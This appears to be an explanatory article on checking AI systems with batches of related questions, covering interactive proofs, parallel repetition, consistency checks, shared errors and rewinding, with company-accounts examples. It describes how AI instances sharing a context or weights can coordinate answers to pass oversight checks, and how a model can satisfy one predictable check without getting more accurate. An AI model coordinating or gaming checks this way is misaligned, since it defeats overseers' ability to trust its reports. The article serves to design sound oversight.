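# Cross-checking AI systems with batches of questions: when a batch adds confidence and how answers can be coordinated

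## Checking an AI system by asking it related questions

A cross-check tests answers that nobody can verify directly. An overseer asks an AI system a set of related questions whose true answers must satisfy a stated relation, then checks whether the replies satisfy it. The overseer can detect an error without knowing any of the true answers, because replies that violate the relation cannot all be true.

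Such methods matter because AI systems produce work that people cannot check directly. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of training a language model to write legal contracts. Somebody has to judge whether every passage of each contract is correct, and paying a person to read a long contract closely to produce one training label would be unreasonably expensive. In other cases, such as a forecast of future events or a chess program's evaluation of a position, the truth is not available at the time. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) deals with such cases and explains why failing a check is more conclusive than passing one. One set of answers that breaks a required relation is enough to show that nobody can fully trust the model's decisions. Passing a check only adds some confidence, because for most relations of interest it is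 hard to prove that a model never breaks them, and a consistent model can still be wrong.

An overseer who wants more confidence in an AI system can ask it more questions. Asking twenty questions together takes less computation than asking them separately, because the model reads the source documents only once. But a model that sees all the questions together can also coordinate its answers, so passing all twenty checks may add much less confidence than passing twenty independent ones.

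### Figures from company accounts

Suppose an AI system has extracted several thousand figures from the filings of hundreds of companies into a table, its report. An analyst wants to rely on the report but has time to look up only a handful of entries. Accounts make a convenient example because their figures have to obey exact rules. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of how well language models find errors in financial statements, formalizes such rules, including that assets equal liabilities plus equity, as constraints across the balance sheet, the income statement and the cash flow statement. Legal contracts are harder in this respect because, as Chen and colleagues explain, classical results on proof by questioning assume a task in exact mathematical form, which human judgment lacks.

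Errors in this kind of work are common enough to worry about. *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026) describes an academic study of 5,000 annual reports. The error rate was 18.24 percent when the AI worked from plain text, 15.75 percent from HTML and 9.19 percent from XBRL, a format in which companies tag each figure for machines to read. The AI more often took a real number from the wrong line or misread its scale than invented a figure, which was rare.

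Errors like that are hard to catch by inspecting one answer at a time. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested ten open models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, with 1,000 questions about 90 filings by 45 US companies. Each answer had to include a page number and a verbatim quote containing the figure, and a program checked both. Depending on the model and setup, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 gave a wrong value for an answerable question and still passed every check. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025. The model quoted the right line, which holds four numbers, but answered −2,874 million instead of 3,145 million, the figure in the next column. The answer passed because the quote was genuine and contained the answer's digits.

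A related question might have exposed the mistake. The analyst starts two separate instances of the model, A and B, and gives both the filing. A must state a total and its two parts, such as a company's revenue and the revenue of each of its two divisions. B must state one of those three figures, which the analyst picks at random. A cannot see which figure B was asked for, and B cannot see A's answers. The check passes if A's two parts add up to its total and B's figure matches A's.

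### The check as a game

The standard vocabulary comes from the theory of interactive proofs, the part of computer science that studies how a weak but honest party can test the claims of a powerful party it does not trust. The *verifier* asks the questions and accepts or rejects. Here the verifier is the analyst, but it could also be a program or a weaker AI model. A *prover* is an untrusted party that answers, here one instance of the AI model working in one context. The *context* is all the text and stored state that the instance can draw on when it answers. A *batch* is a group of questions that the verifier puts to one instance together, in one context.

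A *game* formally specifies how the verifier in a cross-check draws the questions, which prover gets which question, and which answers pass. Holenstein's *Parallel Repetition* writes a game as $G = (P_{XY}, Q)$, where $P_{XY}$ is a probability distribution over pairs of questions and $Q$ is a rule. The verifier draws a pair $(x, y)$, sends $x$ to A and $y$ to B, receives answers $a$ and $b$, and passes them if $Q(x, y, a, b)$ holds. In the accounts example, $x$ names a sum in the filing and $y$ names one of the three figures in that sum. The answer $a$ is three numbers and $b$ is one number.

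A strategy is a pair of functions, $h_a$ and $h_b$, that fix what each prover replies to each question it might get. The *value* of the game is the highest probability of passing that any strategy achieves when the report is false:

$$v(G) = \max_{h_a,\,h_b} \Pr_{XY}\big[\,Q(X, Y, h_a(X), h_b(Y))\,\big]$$

The probability is over the verifier's random choice of questions. Because the provers cannot communicate, $h_a$ takes only A's question as input, and $h_b$ takes only B's.

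Whether $v$ falls below 1 depends on what ties the answers down. If the provers may name any numbers they like, they can settle on a false total and two false parts that add up to it, and they pass every time. Both might read the wrong column throughout, for instance, since last year's figures add up too. Suppose, though, that the report gives a false total of 110 and that the analyst has reliable records of the two parts, 60 and 40. The analyst rejects any reply from B that departs from the reported total or from those records. B's three possible replies are then 110, 60 and 40, which do not add up. A's three figures must add up, so at least one of them differs from B's. The best A can do is to change a single figure, by answering 110, 70 and 40 for example, and the check then passes unless the analyst happens to ask B about the changed one. That happens one time in three, so $v = 2/3$.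 (An analyst with these records would of course just do the sum. In a full set of accounts the conflict can lie hidden among hundreds of overlapping sums, and the value is then closer to 1, because a random question is less likely to hit it.)

The *soundness error* of a procedure is an upper bound on the probability that the verifier accepts a false report. If an analyst runs the check once and accepts the report when it passes, $v$ is such a bound. It is not the probability that an accepted report is false, which also depends on how often reports are false. Suppose a report is equally likely to be true or false before the check, and true reports always pass. If $v = 2/3$, the chance that a report is false after passing one check could be as high as 40 percent.

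### Two instances as two provers

Interactive proofs with a single prover date from 1985. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) added a second prover in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. Much of cryptography relied on the assumption that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), but few candidates were known. Ben-Or and colleagues showed that physically separating the provers could replace this assumption. Their two provers may meet beforehand, agree on a joint strategy and share an endless tape of random bits. Once the verifier starts asking questions, neither prover can send the other a message or see the other's exchange with the verifier. The verifier must accept a true statement with probability at least 2/3, and must accept a false one with probability at most 1/3 whatever the provers do.

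They compared the setup to the questioning of two suspects who have worked long and hard on a joint alibi. The interrogator keeps them in separate rooms and asks questions they could not foresee. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser make the same comparison, using a bank robbery, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*. They add that separation also helps innocent suspects, because each can corroborate the other's story without having heard it.

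The idea is still in use. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) applies it to a kind of formal logical proof and includes a proof-of-concept implementation. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, applied it to neural networks. In one experiment they used GPT-4o for the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini for the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification or contained a planted bug. With either one prover or two, training the models to question and answer each other raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11 percent over a verifier trained alone. The two-prover version did best on the hardest measure, the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and Hammond and Adam-Day caution that the strong results of complexity theory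 do not provide guarantees about trained models.

Two instances of one AI model are much like the suspects. They run on the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds, so any plan that the weights contain is available to both. Experiments suggest that this has a large effect on their answers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models open-ended tasks such as naming a city, with a reward for giving the same answer as another copy of the same model. The copies could not communicate, yet they matched 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 31 percent for pairs of humans. When the reward was for giving *different* answers, the copies still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for humans.

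Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models and found that they often coordinate without communication at least as well as people do. Using models from one family improved the coordination substantially. The same models failed consistently on tasks that call for numerical common sense, but this probably should not reassure someone who checks accounts, because two copies that misread a table in the same way can give matching answers without coordinating.

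So the bare fact that two copies agree is weak evidence that they are right. The theory already allows for this, because the maximum in the definition of $v$ runs over every possible pair of functions, including pairs that a single mind designed together. Common weights cannot give the provers a better plan than the best plan, and $v$ is the score of the best plan. What the theory does require is that A's questions stay out of B's context and B's out of A's. Separate instances meet that condition as long as no common memory, file or tool carries text between them. (So does rewinding, which restores a single model to a saved state before the next question.)

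There remains the matter of chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and two instances that start from the same random seed hold something very like the shared tape of 1988. One might expect this to help them, but it does not raise the value. Let $R$ be the shared randomness, drawn independently of the questions, and let both functions depend on it. Holenstein gives the argument in one line:

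$$\Pr_{RXY}\big[Q(X,Y,h_a(X,R),h_b(Y,R))\big] = \mathop{\mathrm{E}}_{R}\Big[\Pr_{XY}\big[Q(X,Y,h_a(X,R),h_b(Y,R))\big]\Big] \le \Pr_{XY}\big[Q(X,Y,h_a(X,r),h_b(Y,r))\big]$$

for some fixed outcome $r$. The middle expression is an average over the possible outcomes of $R$, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. If the provers toss a shared coin between a plan that passes with probability 2/3 and one that passes with probability 1/3, they pass half the time, and they would do better to use the first plan always. But once they fix $r$, they are back to an ordinary pair of functions, which passes with probability at most $v$. Randomness that each prover keeps to itself is a special case, since the shared tape can hold a separate stretch for each of them. The argument does depend on $R$ being independent of the questions. A seed computed from both provers' questions would amount to a message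 between them.

### From one check to many

When $v = 2/3$, passing a single check is weak evidence, so the verifier will want to repeat it. The verifier can start a fresh pair of instances for every check and draw the questions independently each time. For any fixed setting of the shared randomness, the $n$ results are then independent, and a false report passes each check with probability at most $v$ and all of them with probability at most $v^n$. With $v = 2/3$ and twenty checks, this bound is about one in 3,300. Twenty checks require forty instances, each of which has to read the filing.

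*Parallel repetition* makes do with two. The verifier draws $n$ independent copies of the game, sends A all of its questions at once in one batch and B all of its questions in another, and accepts only if every check passes. Formally, as Holenstein defines it, the $n$-fold repetition of $G$ is a new game, $G^n$. Its questions are two lists, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ for A and $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ for B, and the verifier draws a given pair of lists with probability

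$$P_{XY}(x_1, y_1) \cdot P_{XY}(x_2, y_2) \cdots P_{XY}(x_n, y_n)$$

A and B each reply with a list of $n$ answers. The replies pass $G^n$ only if, for every $i$ from 1 to $n$, the $i$-th answers satisfy the original rule $Q$ for the $i$-th questions. The product shows that the questions are as independent as they were with fresh instances, but the answers need not be independent. A strategy for $G^n$ maps A's whole list of questions to a list of answers, so A's answer about one company's revenue may depend on the nineteen other questions in its batch. A strategy that uses this dependence is called a *coordinated strategy*, or correlated cheating.

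Suppose that when a report is false, the provers can pass one check with probability at most $v$. Early work assumed that their chance of passing $n$ checks in one batch would be at most $v^n$, but Fortnow and colleagues later had to withdraw that assumption from their own proofs as "fallacious". The value of $G^n$, the provers' best chance of passing the whole batch, is at least $v^n$ because they can always play each copy separately. It is at most $v$ because they must pass the first check, and the other questions don't help them do so, since they could have made up such questions themselves from shared randomness. For $v = 2/3$ and $n = 20$, these limits only place the value between one in 3,300 and two in three. At the lower limit, a false report would almost certainly have failed, while at the upper limit the nineteen extra checks add nothing.

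## Choosing checks that a false report can fail

Repeating a check helps only if a false report can fail it. When the value $v$ is 1, $v^n$ is also 1, so the provers have answers that are certain to pass all $n$ fresh checks, however large $n$ is.

Falsehoods of this kind are possible with company accounts. Suppose the model reads figures stated in thousands of dollars as millions. Every entry in its table is then a thousand times too large, so every sum still holds. Misread scales were among the more common errors in the study of annual reports that Lugo described. So before counting checks, the analyst has to work out which false reports the sums would expose, and how often.

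### From broken sums to a value of 0.9

Suppose a full set of accounts contains many overlapping sums, each with a total and two parts, and the report makes a false claim about one figure, such as the group's revenue. The analyst picks a sum at random and asks A for the three figures in it, then picks one of the three at random and asks B for it. As before, A's parts must add up to its total, and B's figure must match A's. The analyst also rejects any answer from B that contradicts the report's claim.

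B is told only the name of one figure, so its strategy amounts to a table with one number for each figure the analyst might ask about. B may as well put the false claim in that table, because any other number in its place fails whenever the analyst asks for that figure.

Now suppose that every table of figures containing the false claim breaks at least 30 percent of the sums, however cleverly the provers adjust the other entries. Then:

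1. With probability at least 0.3, the analyst picks a sum that B's table breaks.
2. A's three figures must add up, and the three in B's table do not, so A must depart from B's table in at least one place.
3. The analyst asks B about that place with probability at least 1/3.

The false report fails with probability at least $0.3 \times 1/3 = 0.1$, so $v \le 0.9$. If the share of broken sums is at least $\varepsilon$ instead of 30 percent, the same steps give

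$$v \le 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{3}$$

*AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) proves this bound for logical formulas, where a clause with three variables replaces a sum. *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels* (2019) gives the bound as $(2+c)/3$, where $c$ is the largest share of the constraints that can hold at once. With $c = 0.7$, the bound is again 0.9.

A check that a false report can pass with a probability of up to 0.9 is usable but weak. If the analyst runs twenty such checks with fresh instances each time, a false report can still pass them all with a probability of up to about 12 percent. It takes 44 checks to bring that upper bound below 1 percent.

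### Where the 30 percent could come from

In complexity theory, the verifier creates the gap by first converting the formula into a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), as Aaronson and colleagues explain. In this encoding, either all the constraints can hold together or a fixed share of them must fail. Companies do not publish their accounts in such an encoding, so the 30 percent is an assumption about the subject matter, and the analyst needs some reason to believe it.

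This assumption is demanding. If the false figure appears in only 2 of 40 sums, the provers can leave every other figure true, and B's table then breaks at most two sums, or 5 percent. A changes one figure in each of those sums, as before. The pair passes each check at least 98.3 percent of the time, so twenty independent checks would still let the false report through about 71 percent of the time.

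This suggests first counting the sums that contain each figure, because a false claim about one figure cannot force more sums than that to break. A better test is to have a program search for the table that contains the false claim and breaks as few sums as possible. Ordinary optimization software can probably find this table when there are a few dozen sums. The analyst can also plant errors in accounts known to be right and see how many relations break. This can refute the assumption but cannot prove it, because a planted error leaves the other figures unchanged, while a prover can alter them to keep the sums consistent.

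For *FinVerBench*, Panda planted 1,942 single errors in the filings of 43 large US companies and ran a program that checked 15 accounting relations. With a very tight tolerance, the program caught 52.8 percent of the errors. It caught every error in the figures that link one statement to another, but only 31 percent of arithmetic errors within a statement and 14.2 percent of errors in year-to-year comparisons. The size of an error hardly mattered at this tolerance, because the program either had a relation that covered the figure or did not, and a false figure that no relation covers is certain to pass. When the program ignored discrepancies below 5 percent, it caught only 21.5 percent of the errors.

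Adding relations to a cross-check helps only if true answers satisfy them. When Panda used 30 relations instead of 15, the program caught every planted error but also flagged every correct filing. Some of the added relations used incomplete data. For instance, capital expenditure is only one part of the cash that a company spends on investing, so the two figures rarely match.

Mistakes in real extraction work do cause sums to fail. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract tables from seven volumes of fiscal documents of the Indian state of Karnataka. Because they had no correct dataset to compare the results with, they checked whether items added up to their stated totals and whether totals extracted from two different tables agreed. Of 2,311 checks, 1,952 (84 percent) passed. About a fifth of the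 sums failed, compared with 4 percent of the two-table comparisons. The checks also helped locate errors. On page 3 of the first volume, for example, one total matched in two of its four columns and failed in the other two, so a person would know which columns to examine. The 84 percent is not an accuracy rate, however, because figures can be wrong and still add up.

### Consistency checks on models without ground truth

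Most subjects have no equivalent of a balance sheet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr describe a more general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The overseer finds a relation $P$ between questions that guarantees a relation $Q$ between their true answers, and checks whether the model's replies satisfy $Q$. The researchers tried this in chess, law and forecasting, with models that are now old.

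The chess engine Leela Chess Zero scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who is winning, so the score should stay the same. It shifted by more than 0.1 in 0.4 percent of 400,000 positions from master games. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should not change the score either, but it did so by more than 0.1 in 6.1 percent of 200,000 artificial positions. On every check, fewer than one position in a thousand shifted by more than 0.5, so an overseer who draws questions at random will rarely find such a large failure. A search algorithm that bred positions to maximize the inconsistency found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. How the overseer chooses questions can therefore matter as much as the relation being checked.

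In the legal experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers altered their criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5 percent, the model went from refusing bail to granting it when the record got worse. Fluri and colleagues think the rate was this low because each case had only a few features, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. A model could pass this check by applying a rule that is legally wrong.

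For forecasting, a violation counted as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the negation check, for example, a violation was strong if the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to less than 80 percent or more than 120 percent. The last column of the table gives results for GPT-4 when it was prompted to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
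|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Steady change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The special prompt nearly eliminated strong violations of the relation it targeted but did not reduce them for the others. Relying on a single, predictable relation is therefore risky, because a model can learn to satisfy it without getting better at the task.

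Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting work to ten checks. They measured each inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. They note that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes several of the checks, including negation and paraphrase. But that forecaster fails the check on conditional probabilities, which requires the probability of $P$, times the probability of $Q$ given $P$, to equal the probability of both. The product is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, whereas the forecaster's answer for both is $0.5$.

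The conditional check was also among the most informative, which may not be a coincidence. Across the forecasters tested, its violations correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. These numbers are only suggestive, because the sample of forecasters was small and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Still, it seems sensible to try the laziest strategy one can think of on a proposed check, and to discard the check if the strategy passes.

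Newer models mostly pass the simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it covered did very well on two of them. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on a harder check, the law of total probability. For example, a model might read an inspection log and estimate the chance of some event, then the chance of each of three possible faults, and then the chance of the event given each fault. The first estimate should equal the average of the last three, weighted by the chances of the faults. Potash asked each question in a separate call so that the model could not see its other answers.

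GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average contradictions of less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger ones, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Within every model, bigger contradictions went with bigger errors, so the check was informative about accuracy. But answers with almost no contradiction were still wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, depending on the model, which is roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

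Forcing answers to agree does not reliably make them more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of doing this with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news and still gave inconsistent forecasts. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts. Moving the forecasts mathematically onto a consistent set removed every violation but improved the score by only 2.8 percent. A language model without special training also removed every violation, but made the score 4 percent worse. A model they trained to read the forecaster's reasoning did best, improving the score by 9.3 percent, though it left some violations in place. An overseer who ranked these methods by consistency alone would have put the most accurate one below the least accurate.

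### Errors that models share

Answers can also agree because every instance makes the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's answer to each question 15 times and looked for *self-consistent errors*, where all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose. A standard detection method that looks for disagreement between samples did about as well as guessing on these errors, and sometimes worse.

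The obvious response is to use another company's model for B. This helps a good deal when the second model can answer the question correctly, but much less when it can't. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6 percent of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B. They counted everything that Qwen got consistently wrong, including questions that the larger Llama model could answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted only questions that both models got wrong. They found that when two models on one leaderboard both missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance.

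Progress in AI may be making this worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more errors in common, even when different companies built them, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend in a set of 130 models. The most telling recent measurement comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known answers. The three models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of $\bar\rho = 0.56$, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

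$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

So three votes from three companies held about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent votes. The formula does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Pairing a frontier model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time.

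Models tend to share errors in other subjects too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model correctly answered 98.4 percent of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

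Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often two models would make the same mistake in reading accounts, since the tests offer only a few wrong options and a figure can be wrong in countless ways. But only a few wrong figures are tempting, such as those in the next column, the previous year or the line below, so two models may still misread a table in the same way. Using a second company's model does not lower $v$, because $v$ already allows for the best plan that any two provers could follow. It does help against honest mistakes that the second model doesn't share.

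### Questions with known answers

The remedy is to compare some of the replies with the truth. In a *known-answer check*, the overseer asks a question whose answer they already know or can look up, and rejects the reply if it is wrong. The analyst might look up a few figures in the filings and mix questions about them with the rest, worded so that the model cannot identify them. Comparing models with each other cannot catch a mistake that they all make, but a known-answer check catches it the first time the analyst asks about a looked-up figure that the mistake affects.

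Known answers can also strengthen the cross-checks. In the earlier example of a false total, reliable records of the two parts brought the value down from 1 to 2/3. Likewise, once the analyst knows one figure for certain, a table in the wrong units must either contradict that figure or include it and break the sums that use it. For this purpose, it makes sense to look up figures that enter many sums, such as total assets. To estimate how many entries are wrong, it is better to draw entries at random from the whole report, since the figures that are easiest to look up may also be the easiest for the model to read.

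A theoretical result supports preferring known answers where they are available. *Peer-prediction* schemes reward people for reports that fit the reports of others, for instance when students grade each other's work. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares such schemes with a much simpler one. With some probability, a trusted evaluator such as a teaching assistant assesses the same work, and the student's reward depends on agreeing with the evaluator. Otherwise the student gets the reward unconditionally. The simpler scheme gave stronger guarantees of honest effort than a large set of peer-prediction schemes and needed fewer trusted evaluations. This result is about people who respond to rewards, so it applies to an AI model only by analogy.

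A trusted set also lets the overseer measure shared errors directly, and Hossain and colleagues recommend doing this before relying on agreement. An analyst who has looked up fifty figures can ask two models for all of them and count how often both give the same wrong number. If that happens even two or three times, their agreement on other figures deserves little weight.

The analyst has time for only a few lookups, whether the questions go to separate instances or to one model that the analyst rewinds. Independent checks against known answers reinforce one another, even in a single batch. But if 1 percent of the entries in a report are wrong, twenty random lookups will find no errors 82 percent of the time. The analyst still depends on the sums for the thousands of entries that nobody will look up.

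## Deciding which questions share a context

A sum is a useful check only if the model cannot adjust its answers to fit it, which depends on what the model can see when it answers. Twenty checks of the usual kind require forty questions, twenty for A and twenty for B. The analyst could put all forty in one context, give A's twenty to one instance and B's twenty to another, or open a fresh context for every question. The analyst could also let one instance read the filing, save its state, and restore that state before each question.

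### One context, two contexts or forty

In a single context, the model can read B's question before it answers A's. In the earlier example of a report with a false total of 110, the analyst has records of the two parts, 60 and 40. Two separate instances could pass that check at most two times in three, but a model that sees both questions can leave the figure B is asked about unchanged. If B's question is about the first part, the model gives 110, 60 and 50 as A's answer and 60 as B's. If it is about the total or the second part, the model gives 110, 70 and 40 as A's answer and repeats the 110 or the 40 as B's. The model always passes, so the value of the check rises from 2/3 to 1, and repeating the check twenty times doesn't make a failure any more likely.

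The analyst could keep everything in one conversation but hold back B's question until the model has answered A's. That would work for this check, because the model commits to three figures before it learns which one the analyst will compare with the records. It doesn't help with a pure consistency check, which compares the replies only with each other. The model can look back at its first answer and repeat the figure, so the value is still 1. This can happen even if the model isn't scheming. A model that misread a column when answering A's question may copy the wrong number into its answer to B's.

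Putting A's questions in one context and B's in another prevents this copying. This setup is parallel repetition. Each prover can still coordinate its answers within its own list, so the provers' best chance of passing all twenty checks is between $v^{20}$ and $v$, depending on the game.

The analyst can get a better guarantee, more slowly, by sending the same two instances one question each and waiting for both replies before sending the next pair. Unlike in a batch, A has to answer its first question before it sees the other nineteen. Each instance remembers the earlier questions, but the analyst drew the next pair independently of them, so remembering them doesn't help. Whatever has happened so far, the instances pass the next check with probability at most $v$, so they pass all $n$ with probability at most $v^n$.

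If each question gets a fresh context, no answer can depend on any other question. The bound is again $v^n$, but forty instances now have to read the filing.

### Restoring a saved state

The fourth arrangement gets the same independence from a single reading. Most of its theory comes from *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the fact that an AI model often runs on a machine the overseer controls, whereas the prover in ordinary cryptography usually runs on somebody else's. The overseer can therefore rewind the model between questions.

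An interactive proof in which the verifier has this power is a *rewindable interactive proof* (RIP). For any given claim, the definition describes the prover by a function $P$ that maps a list of messages from the verifier, $(m_1, \ldots, m_j)$, to the prover's next reply. The verifier may query this function on any list it likes, and may choose each list in the light of earlier replies. Querying it on a list amounts to restoring the state that the prover was in after all but the last message, and then sending the last one. An honest prover must always convince the verifier of a true claim. The proof has soundness error $\delta$ if, for every false claim and *every* function $\tilde{P}$ from lists of messages to replies,

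$$\Pr\big[V^{\tilde{P}} \text{ accepts}\big] \le \delta$$

where $V^{\tilde{P}}$ is the verifier with the power to query $\tilde{P}$, and the probability is over the verifier's random choices. As Guan and colleagues point out, this asks for less than an ordinary proof does. An ordinary proof has to withstand any prover, including one that remembers everything the verifier has asked. An RIP only has to withstand provers that the verifier can really rewind.

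In the accounts example, the first message is the filing and the second is a question about one figure. Once the analyst has saved the model's state after the first message, each possible question has exactly one answer, whether or not the analyst asks it. These answers form a fixed table, which the model cannot revise to suit the analyst's questions because each run from the saved state includes only one question.

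A model that picks its words partly at random also fits the definition, provided the saved state includes the random numbers it will use. Otherwise the same question could get different answers on different visits, and there would be no single table.

A fixed table makes B unnecessary, because B was there to hold A to one number for each figure. With a model that can be rewound, the analyst asks for the total, restores the state, asks for the first part, restores the state again and asks for the second part. The analyst then checks whether the parts add up to the total and whether any reply contradicts the report. If, as before, every table containing the false claim breaks at least 30 percent of the sums, the false report fails each check with probability at least 0.3, compared with the 0.1 guaranteed by the version with A and B. Bringing the chance of passing every check below 1 percent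 therefore takes 13 checks instead of 44, or 39 short questions instead of 88.

Guan and colleagues prove the general relation. If an RIP has soundness error $\delta$ and its verifier asks at most $q$ questions, two separate provers can replace the rewindable one. The first answers all the questions, and the second answers one of them, which the verifier picks at random. The soundness error is then at most

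$$1 - \frac{1 - \delta}{q}$$

With $\delta = 0.7$ and $q = 3$, this gives 0.9, the same as for A and B. In the other direction, the analyst can run any two-prover check on one rewindable model by labeling each question as A's or B's, and the soundness error stays the same.

### Why the guarantee carries over

The same idea works for much more elaborate proofs. In an *interactive oracle proof* (IOP), the prover writes out long strings and the verifier reads only a few positions in each. The verifier can rely on a few positions because the prover cannot change a string after writing it. But the strings may be far too long to send.

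Guan and colleagues show how to turn any IOP into an RIP in which the prover computes each of the IOP's strings but does not send it. To read position $q$ of the $j$-th string, the verifier restores the prover to the moment it completed that string and asks for that one symbol.

A dishonest prover might never have composed a string at all, and might make up each symbol on the spot. The proof of the lemma shows that this would not help. Let $m_1, \ldots, m_{j-1}$ be the messages that the verifier sent before the $j$-th string was due, and define

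$$s_j(q) = \tilde{P}(m_1, \ldots, m_{j-1}, q)$$

This is the string whose symbol at each position is what the prover would reply if the verifier asked for that position. It depends only on messages the prover already had, so a cheating prover in the original IOP could have sent exactly this string. The verifier would then have seen the same symbols and made the same decision. So the verifier accepts a false claim no more often than in the original IOP, and the soundness error is unchanged.

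The error bounds of repeated runs then multiply. The protocol that Guan and colleagues build has an error of at most 1/3 per run. The verifier restores the prover to its initial state before each run, draws its questions afresh, and accepts only if every run accepts. The prover is the same function in every run, because no run queries it on anything from another run. The results are therefore independent, and the error after $R$ runs is at most $3^{-R}$. Thirteen runs bring it below one in a million.

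### Conclusions that survive a few wrong answers

The protocol verifies computations that consult an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as a person's judgment or an outside database. The oracle could be the analyst looking up facts in the filings. Suppose the AI system has read the filings of 800 companies, 521 of which made a profit, and falsely reports that at most half did. To support that conclusion, it has to be wrong about at least 121 companies.

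A computation is *$\varepsilon$-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. In this example $\varepsilon = 120/800 = 0.15$. The protocol uses robustness as follows:

1. The prover fixes a claimed answer to every question that the computation would put to the oracle.
2. It proves, by an ordinary IOP, that these answers lead to the reported conclusion. This step involves no oracle, because the claimed answers take its place.
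3. The verifier picks $t = \lceil (\ln 6)/\varepsilon \rceil$ of the claimed answers at random and compares them with the oracle's.

If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the claimed answers must be wrong. The chance that the sample misses all of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^t \le e^{-\varepsilon t} \le \frac{1}{6}$$

For the 800 companies, $t$ is 12. The other half of the 1/3 comes from two possible errors, each with probability at most 1/12. The IOP may accept an invalid computation. The prover also stores its answers in an error-correcting code, and the step that recovers the sampled answers from this code may return a wrong one.

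The order of the steps matters because a prover that knew which twelve companies the analyst would look up could tell the truth about those and lie about others. Rewinding fixes all 800 answers in advance without anyone having to send them.

Chen and colleagues, who introduced the robustness assumption, argue that it is natural when the oracle is human judgment, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a handful of different judgments would overturn doesn't mean much anyway. They also suggest creating robustness by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. But a single error refutes some claims, such as the claim that every entry in the table is correct, and the verifier would have to check every answer to test them. Even a conclusion that can tolerate errors in 1 percent of the answers needs 180 lookups per run. This method therefore suits conclusions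 that the analyst draws from the whole table much better than it suits individual figures.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels and is right 59.4 percent of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether more than half of the guesses were a given digit. They used between $2^8$ (256) and $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) views per image and tested up to 50 images at each setting.

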